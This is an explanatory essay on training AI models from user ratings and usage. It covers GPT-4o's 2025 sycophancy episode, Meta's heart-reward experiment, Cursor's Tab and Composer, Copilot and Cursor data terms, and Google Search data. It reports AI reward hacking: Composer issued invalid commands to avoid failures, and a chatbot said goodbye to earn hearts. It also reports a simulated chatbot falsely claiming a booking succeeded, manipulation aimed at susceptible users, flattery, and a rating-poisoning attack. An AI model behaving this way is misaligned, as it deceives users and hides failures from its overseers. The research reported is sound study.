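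A fairer transfer would not be hard to design. The buyer could ask users at their next login whether to move their chats and, separately, whether it may train on them. It could delete the accounts of users who did not return within, say, six months. The judge can attach such conditions to his approval, although under the November contract the order could impose only obligations that the buyer had accepted. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew over the conditions, the right to buy the platform would pass to the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, which might not accept them either.

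## How ratings from ChatGPT users made a model flatter them

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess which replies they liked, as a developer training on Character.AI's chats would. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of its GPT-4o model partly on these ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

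Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how it can arise when a model learns to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of giving better answers.

### The April 2025 update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. Each update combined many smaller changes that staff had tested separately. In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

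OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of each user, and used fresher data. Each change had seemed beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and that memory can sometimes make flattery worse.

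OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It did not publish the weight of the new signal or compare the model with a version trained without it, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI says it already used ratings to teach its models and blames the episode on too much attention to "short-term feedback".

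Before its release, the new model did well in most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also asks experienced employees to chat with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

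The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI had rewarded the model for pleasing users and then tested whether it pleased them, so a good result mainly confirmed that the training had worked. Meta caught a bad version of its AI characters in an A/B test because users liked it less than the reward model had predicted, but OpenAI's users liked the version that its reward signal favored.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

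OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good. Volunteers would try some models earlier, and the company would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

### How a small weight changes the preferred answer

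Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her manager criticised her report this morning, and asks it to check the resignation letter she wants to send within the hour. ChatGPT could correct the letter and suggest she wait until tomorrow, because one harsh comment is a weak reason to leave without another job. Or it could correct the letter and tell her that she knows her worth and that sending it would be brave.

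A reward model trained on annotators' judgements might give the honest answer a quality score of 0.80 and the flattering one 0.77. The scores are close because both answers are polite and both fix the spelling. Suppose also that 50% of the users who rate the honest answer give it a thumbs-up, compared with 90% for the flattering one. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple way to combine the two is a weighted average:

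R = (1 − w) × q + w × a

Here R is the total reward, q is the quality score, a is the approval rate and w is the weight on approval.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| 0.05 | 0.785 | 0.777 |
| 0.10 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.809 |

At a weight of 5% the honest answer still wins, and at 10% it loses. The two answers tie when the advantage in quality exactly offsets the disadvantage in approval:

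w = Δq / (Δq + Δa) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.40) ≈ 0.07

Δq is the gap in quality and Δa the gap in approval. In the pancake example, annotators can check whether spelt contains gluten, so the buckwheat recipe might score 0.90 for quality and the spelt recipe 0.20. Even if the spelt recipe's charm earned it 40 points more approval, the weight on approval would have to exceed 64% for it to score higher overall. A 10% weight would therefore leave most factual answers unchanged but change the advice about the resignation. This may be why the new GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's automated tests, many of which covered subjects such as maths and coding.

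Training then magnifies a small advantage. Suppose a company picks training examples much as Meta does, taking the highest-scoring of four replies to each message, and one reply in ten is flattering at first. If flattering replies score slightly higher, they will make up 34% of the new training examples, because that is the chance that at least one of the four is flattering (1 − 0.9⁴). If the next version flatters at that rate, a second round raises the share to 81%. If honest replies score slightly higher instead, a single round cuts flattery from 10% to 0.01%. Real training is slower because developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its previous version, but the direction still depends on which kind of reply scores higher.

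### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

A published Meta experiment shows the effect of different weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which Meta AI replies users would mark with a heart emoji. Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so the team raised the share to one in ten in the training data.

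They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert annotations. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
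| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often add a heart to a friendly farewell, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, whether or not the user wanted to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Per 100,000 replies, the highest weight produced about 28 more hearts and 2,080 more replies containing a goodbye.

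Han and colleagues write that the method raises hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but by their own figures the highest weight cut the helpfulness score by 16%. They preferred a weight of 0.1, which cut it by under 5%.

The hearts mostly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers and sometimes marked down justified refusals. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where annotators would also find it hardest to say which answer is correct. OpenAI's signal was probably more informative than Meta's because its ratings included thumbs-downs, which usually mean that something went wrong, while hearts record only enthusiasm.

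### Whether people prefer flattery

The resignation example assumes that people approve of flattery much more than of honesty. The best evidence on this comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

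That test used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. GPT-4o therefore already tended to side with its users, and the April update made this worse.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum's readers that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

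After that one conversation, people whose chatbot had agreed with them felt 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

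The live experiment probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to honesty. According to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared agreement with condemnation, and some participants who were condemned may have been right to rate their chatbot lower. There was no neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence, because the critical replies there matched the verdict of human readers, and participants still preferred the flattering ones.

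The measured preference was smaller than in the resignation example. If flattery raised approval by nine points, the weight on approval would have to reach 25% before the flattering answer scored higher. But a rating on a seven-point scale does not translate exactly into thumbs-ups, and people who press the button may feel more strongly than the average participant.

Telling people that advice came from an AI did little to reduce its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

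### Learning which users to flatter

A model can also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulation, before OpenAI's update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small Llama chatbot in repeated rounds on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to go back to a harmful habit such as drug use.

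Williams and colleagues set up their experiment so that only 2% of the users would reward the chatbot for encouraging their habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looked at average ratings or read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

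In another setting the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Later studies with real people have confirmed parts of this picture. Meta's experiment showed that live users' approval pushes a model towards whatever earns it, most strongly in emotional conversations. In the *Science* study, flattery influenced participants of different ages, personalities and levels of familiarity with AI, so the susceptible group may be much larger than 2%. But neither study tested whether a model learns to treat some real users differently from others, so the evidence for targeting still comes from simulations.

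Personalisation would make targeting easier. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that takes a user's past conversations into account. Models trained with it followed instructions and suited individual users better than strong alternatives did. Such a reward model could learn that one user likes short answers, but also that another likes to be told he is right. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, which points to the same danger.

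### What users know that annotators do not

A company could avoid these problems by ignoring its users' ratings and relying on paid annotators. But annotators follow guidelines the company wrote, and they usually don't have to use the answers they rate. An annotator comparing two sets of instructions for repairing a boiler may prefer the more fluent one, while a plumber who has followed it can report that the valve turns the other way.

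Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much users' comments help a model fix its answers. They collected 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer or corrected it. They had a model rewrite each answer with and without the user's comment, then used a stronger model to judge whether each rewrite had fixed the problem. A large model fixed it in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without, and a small model in 53% with it and 26% without.

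They also planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and supplied comments that pointed out the mistake. The large model fixed 96% of the errors when it was given a comment and 86% when it wasn't. The small model fixed 78% with a comment and 43% without.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little benefit because they asked an AI judge which of two answers was better, and such judges often miss the correction. In the real conversations where only the rewrite that used the comment fixed the problem, the judge preferred that rewrite 34% of the time when the large model had written both rewrites, and 54% when the small one had. Models also judged less accurately on problems they could not fix without help, so a user's correction may be most useful where an AI judge is least able to recognise it.

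This is good evidence that users' comments contain information the model lacks, but the figures for real conversations are less certain. When people checked the AI judge's verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, their agreement with it was weak, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The test also counts a rewrite as successful if it deals with the user's complaint. If a user wrongly insisted that spelt is safe for coeliacs, a rewrite that gave in might count as a success, which is the problem OpenAI ran into. In the planted examples the comments were always right, because the model that wrote them knew what the error was.

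*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found users' comments much harder to use. The study covered two public collections of conversations. One was WildChat, whose contributors got free use of a chatbot in return for sharing their chats, and the other came from a website where people compare chatbots. Praise was rare, and the messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users on the comparison site praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, to encourage it to go further.

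Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Vicuna, to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. When they used conversations from the comparison site, Vicuna's score on an easy test did not change, and its score on a harder one fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They also trained Vicuna on criticised replies that a stronger model had rewritten. When the stronger model saw the users' complaints, Vicuna's score on the easy test rose from 6.1 to 6.7, but its score on the hard test fell to 24.5. When the stronger model did not see them, Vicuna scored 28.7 on the hard test. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model worse at following precise instructions. An AI judge marked both tests and may have undervalued some of the corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would predict. The automatic method for finding comments also caught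 only about a third of them in a realistic check.

A newer training method had more success with the same kind of data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, using each user's next message as the training signal. The model improved on all four tests of chat quality, instruction-following and knowledge. Training on unfiltered conversations made it slightly worse at maths and coding. These tests do not measure flattery, so a model could do well on them and still become more sycophantic.

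Written corrections seem safer to train on than thumbs-ups, because somebody can check them. The company can confirm that spelt contains gluten, but it can't look up whether the resignation advice deserved a thumbs-up. Corrections still need sorting, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that only 48% of users' comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Many of the others were personal requests, such as making a pasta recipe vegan, and training on all of them would push one person's preferences onto everyone else.

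### Planting false information through ratings

Anyone with an account can rate answers, including people who want to damage the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what one such user could do with only prompts and ratings. They mixed malicious ratings into ordinary ones for two small open models. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked a false financial claim in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without them. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who ran only such tests would not notice the attack.

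The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore can't count on honest ratings to outweigh the malicious ones.

The danger is smaller when people ask open questions. In those tests the models mostly still gave the correct information, and the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers after far fewer malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial chatbots, whose makers may already screen ratings. One sensible defence is to limit how much any account can influence training, as Google does with each phone that trains Gboard, though an attacker could open many accounts.

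### Whether the safeguards work

Before training, Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This reduced the harm in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. Adding examples of safe behaviour did not help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could have convinced a developer that the problem was solved.

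Han and colleagues also tried to filter out hearts that worked against safety, but this helped only marginally. Filters can also remove too much. If a company lets an AI judge decide which corrections to keep, the judge may discard those it does not understand.

Another safeguard is to keep a separate quality score, as Meta did for helpfulness. Combined with a low weight on hearts, this limited the damage, although the chatbot still said goodbye almost three times as often as before. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a stricter version in which hearts count only for replies that score well on helpfulness. In the resignation example, a minimum quality score of 0.78 would rule out the flattering answer. With a minimum of 0.75, both answers would qualify and the choice between them would depend on approval. The method therefore works only if annotators look for flattery and lower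 the quality score for it.

OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before release, which would fill the most obvious gap in its old process. Cheng and colleagues have published the conversations and the automatic scoring method from their study, so any developer can now run such a test. It would probably catch a model that flatters everyone, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. A model that flatters only 2% of users could still pass, as the simulated one did, unless the test included conversations with similar users.

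OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain in either account how it would measure this. If it counts how often people come back, it may reward flattery again. Participants in the *Science* study were more willing to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A better measure would be to ask the woman with the resignation letter a month later whether the advice was good, though few people would answer and waiting for answers would slow training.

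In April 2025 the best warning came from employees who talked to the model and felt that something was off. Their impressions were vague, and a company that delayed every release over such doubts would release very little. OpenAI could have asked those employees to find the conversations that bothered them, then shown these to annotators. That would have taken days and might have identified the problem before 500 million people had access to the model.

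## Coding assistants that learn from accepted suggestions

Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, constantly react to its suggestions as they work, whereas Meta AI's users rarely put a heart on a reply. Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change to the code, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or ignores it. Cursor trains the model on these reactions and releases a new version within hours.

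### Why a rejection has to cost something

Cursor's Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It received more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described it in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* in September 2025. If Tab made a suggestion every time, programmers would keep stopping to read wrong guesses. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a small separate model to filter its suggestions. A programmer who examined Copilot in 2022 found that this model scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and that Copilot hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when the programmer is unlikely to accept a suggestion.

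To do this, Cursor rewards an accepted suggestion and penalises a rejected one. In its simplified example, an acceptance earns 0.75, a rejection costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward makes no suggestion below that. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

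Cursor then adjusts the model with a policy gradient, which in its basic form is

∇J = average of R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. J is the average reward, and ∇ is the rate at which a quantity changes as the model's internal numbers change. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

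Suppose programmers accept a certain suggestion one time in ten, and the model shows it half the time. In 100 cases, the model shows it 50 times, and programmers accept it 5 times and reject it 45 times. With a reward of 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection, the total is 5 × 0.75 − 45 × 0.25 = −7.5, so the update makes the model show the suggestion less often. Without the penalty for rejections, the total would be +3.75, and the model would show it more often.

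If a single number θ sets the probability of showing the suggestion, q = σ(θ), the gradient is q(1 − q) times the average reward for showing it. With the penalty, the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.15) = −0.0375, and one update with a step size of 10 lowers q from 50% to 41%. Without the penalty, q rises to 55%, and later updates push it towards 100%, because any suggestion that is occasionally accepted has a positive average reward.

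The formula averages over the model's own actions, so reactions to an earlier version are of little use for improving the current one. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to collect reactions to it, which took between an hour and a half and two hours per cycle. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need about eight days to collect as many reactions as Cursor collects in two hours.

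The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor gave no absolute acceptance rate. If programmers typed the same amount with each model, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Dropping suggestions that nobody would have accepted could raise the rate by 27% on its own, so most of the gain may have come from Tab learning when not to make a suggestion.

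Jackson and colleagues do not specify what counts as a rejection. An open-source imitation of their method, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. Under this rule, a suggestion also counts as rejected if a colleague interrupts the programmer for those ten seconds.

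### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor also uses live use to train Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from users' sessions into reward signals, and it tests the new version before releasing it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

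Cursor disclosed two ways Composer learned to game this reward. At first, the company discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. If a successful edit earns 1 and a failed one earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average. An invalid command earns 0 because the example never reaches training. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts invalid commands as failures, though it hasn't explained how it noticed the behavior.

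In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward included no penalty for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise because asking is often the right thing to do. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time could easily have missed the pattern. Cursor saw in its monitoring data that the share of replies containing edits was falling steeply, and changed the reward.

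Both tricks exploit the rule that doing nothing earns zero reward, which works well for Tab. A programmer loses little when Tab shows nothing, because he can type the line himself, but when Composer does nothing, the job he asked for is left undone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users complain when the work isn't done. Simulated training doesn't prevent cheating, since Cursor also found unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks. But users complain only about faults they notice and dislike, and they liked the fault in a model that OpenAI trained on ratings.

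### What acceptance measures

When a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, Cursor gets a signal that the code looked useful at that moment. The code may still be insecure, or the programmer may delete it the next day. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub, 2022) found that the acceptance rate predicted programmers' sense of their own productivity better than measures of how long the accepted code survived.

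Developers can feel more productive with AI tools while working more slowly. The research organisation METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and allowed AI tools, mainly Cursor, on about half of the tasks, chosen at random (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and many said they often had to make major changes to the code. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared. The misjudgement matters more for training than the slowdown does, because Cursor trains on programmers' judgement of its suggestions.

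*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. The comparison covers everything people did with Cursor, so it cannot separate the effect of training on accepted suggestions from the effect of using AI.

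Acceptance is likely to be most misleading about security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them but secure code for only 10.5%, so more than four in five working solutions had a security hole. Zhao and colleagues had picked features in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday work. But a user who tries such a feature sees that it works and keeps it, so a login page that stores passwords unencrypted would earn the same reward as a secure one.

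Composer's reward is better than Tab's in this respect, because an edit that the user soon removes counts against the model. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks and users to judge complete results, which should make the feedback less frequent but clearer. Someone will still have to test for faults that users overlook.

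### GitHub Copilot's new terms

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, used to state that it did not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). On 25 March 2026, it announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out (GitHub, *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as they are with most chatbots. GitHub says this is because its contracts with them prohibit such training.

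The data GitHub collects from Copilot users includes their prompts, the code Copilot reads around the cursor, file names, comments, how they move around a project, and the suggestions they accept or change. Changes are more informative than acceptance alone because they show what the programmer thought was wrong. GitHub may keep the data for up to five years, according to The New Stack's *GitHub will train AI models on your Copilot data* (2026), and may share it with Microsoft for training.

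GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft's employees, and it cites "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages" as evidence that this worked. It also expects more secure suggestions, but its announcement gives no security figures.

GitHub promises not to train on the contents of private repositories, the project folders that only invited people can see, while they are "at rest", meaning stored on its servers. But Copilot has to read a private file to help with it, and GitHub may train on whatever Copilot reads. If a programmer uses Copilot throughout a project for several months, GitHub could train on much of that project.

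Opting out does not affect public repositories, because GitHub has a separate licence to train on those. It also applies only from the day the user opts out, and the terms are ambiguous about data GitHub has already collected.

GitHub gave users clear notice, emailing them a month ahead and showing a banner. It also kept the settings of people who had opted out of an earlier form of data collection. One Reddit user thanked it for not making the change silently. Others complained that the opt-out instructions conflicted, because the announcement pointed to the "Privacy" settings and the email to the Copilot settings. In Europe and the UK, GitHub relies on legitimate interest, as Meta does.

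JetBrains, which also makes programming tools, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Detailed Code-Related Data Collection* that it trains its models on users' data only if they explicitly allow it and never shares the data with third parties. It presumably gets less data because it requires permission.

### Code that belongs to someone else

Programmers often don't own the code they work on. Suppose a freelancer with a Copilot Pro account builds a booking system for a dental clinic. Copilot reads the clinic's code and perhaps a test file containing real patients' appointments. The clinic is a bystander, like Ana in her sister's chats. It has no agreement with GitHub and can't opt out, because the setting belongs to the freelancer's account.

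The clinic is worse off than Ana in one way, because the GDPR protects information about people but not business secrets. The patients could object to the use of their names, but they know even less about Copilot than the clinic does. GitHub uses filters to remove sensitive data, which may catch a name or a password but are unlikely to catch a confidential detail such as an unusual way of scheduling appointments.

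GitHub's terms make the user responsible for having the right to post any content he did not create. If the clinic's contract forbids sharing its code, the freelancer could break it by not turning off the training setting. He may also have signed the contract before April 2026, when using Copilot did not yet involve training.

Large employers are better protected. GitHub excludes data from enterprise-owned repositories, and employers can write rules for their staff. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires people at the university to use only its Copilot licences on its code. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must switch off training and get written approval in advance. The university cannot see the settings of personal accounts, so it depends on people following the rule.

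### Cursor's Privacy Mode and the training of Grok

When Cursor's Privacy Mode is on, Cursor doesn't train on the customer's data, and its agreements with outside AI companies generally stop them from storing it or training on it. Privacy Mode has exceptions for suspected abuse and for some specially marked models. When it is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editing actions and train its models on them, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

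According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. This gives an employer the control that the dental clinic lacks. It also means Cursor probably learns more from individuals than from teams, whose code a colleague is more likely to review.

Users who left Privacy Mode off were agreeing to help Cursor train its own models, but their data may also have been used to train a model with another company. In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, released a model they had trained together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" showing how developers work with code and AI agents. Cursor did not say whose data this was or which users had agreed. If it kept to its policy, the data came only from people who had Privacy Mode off.

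Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that it was part of SpaceX. In April, before it owned Cursor, SpaceX agreed to supply it with computing power and to work with it on improving models, including Grok, according to the blogger onyxdigital's account of SpaceX's quarterly report in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*. In an undated entry in the app directory of Slack, a workplace messaging service, Cursor says it may store data to improve its product "but never for third-party training". Cursor could argue that Grok 4.5 is its own model because Cursor helped to train it. But SpaceXAI also offers the model in its own products, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, so a user could reasonably feel that Cursor had broken its promise.

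Cursor revised its data policy on 15 July, a week after the release. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, Cursor added SpaceXAI to the AI companies whose policies it tells users to consult. Cursor also removed a statement that it may share prompts with a model's provider when the user selects that model, and a promise not to do so for accounts created before 15 October 2025. Owners of those older accounts lost a written assurance, though the deletions don't prove that Cursor began sharing more.

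The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, an AI agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX. The investigation alone doesn't show that confidential data was misused. However, Cursor has admitted that an old copy of its own codebase accidentally went into Grok 4.5's training, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, the company's own test. A similar mistake could let a client's code into training.

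Users also have few ways to check what a coding tool sends. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes how a researcher discovered that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, was uploading entire repositories to the company's cloud storage. The repositories may have contained passwords and other credentials. SpaceXAI said it would delete the data, but developers may still have to replace any uploaded credentials.

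In August Cursor began hosting code, in competition with GitHub. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that the service, Cursor Origin, was on by default for paid plans but had no published data terms as of 18 August. A host holds the whole project, including files that no assistant has opened. GitHub makes a narrow promise about stored private code, but a clinic whose freelancer moved its booking system to Origin that week would not have had even that limited protection.

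## Google Search and whether user data locks out rivals

Google was learning from its users long before Cursor or ChatGPT existed. It records what people search for and which results they click, and uses this data to improve results for later users. By 2020 it handled nearly 90% of American searches. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had used illegal contracts to protect this monopoly. Part of the case depended on whether rivals could build a good search engine without as much user data as Google had.

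### How searches improve the results

Suppose a man searches Google for "pancakes no wheat". He leaves the first result, a page about wheat allergies, after five seconds, but stays on the third, a buckwheat recipe, long enough to cook from it. Google's log now holds his query, the results in the order he saw them, what he did with each, and details such as his location and device type. The US government's lawyers called all this "user-side data" in a part of their proposed findings headed *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*.

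If many people behave as he did, Google can move the recipe up. Mehta's ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), describes several systems that learn this way, including Navboost, which draws on 13 months of users' clicks. User data also helps Google decide which web pages to visit and how often, and work out what a misspelt query means.

Clicks are implicit feedback and can mislead, since people click the top result partly because it is at the top. Suppose the first result usually gets 30% of the clicks and the third gets 10%, but for this query the allergy page in first place gets 33% and the recipe in third gets 20%. The allergy page has more clicks, but only 1.1 times the usual share for its position, while the recipe has twice the usual share. A search engine that ignored position would keep the allergy page on top, where it would keep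 getting clicks that seemed to justify its ranking. Google also pays human raters to score results, which gives it a check on the click data.

Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, the largest rival, handled about 6% of American searches and would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google did in 13 months. The gap was widest for rare queries. In a comparison of 3.7 million different phrases searched on the two engines, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. For most of the phrases compared, Bing had no clicks to learn from and had to rely on similar queries and the text of the pages.

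Google got this volume partly through contracts, although Mehta accepted that it had the best search engine. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple, mostly to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. These contracts covered about half of American searches. Mehta concluded that they denied rivals the queries they needed to improve their search engines, which made it harder for those rivals to compete for the next contract.

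### When the loop tips a market

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models two firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality. User data lowers the cost of improving quality, so the firm with more users can improve its product for less and attract still more users. In the model, the market tips, meaning that it moves towards a single dominant firm, "under very mild conditions". Neither firm then has much reason to innovate, because the smaller one cannot catch up at a cost worth paying and the larger one has little to fear. The dominant firm may also be able to carry its advantage into a neighbouring market.

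A simpler model than theirs assumes that the amount of data, n, is proportional to the number of users and that error is proportional to n^(−c). If the leader has r times as many users as its rival, the rival's error is r^c times the leader's. When the leader has nine times as many users, the rival's error is 12% higher if c is 0.05 and 93% higher if c is 0.3.

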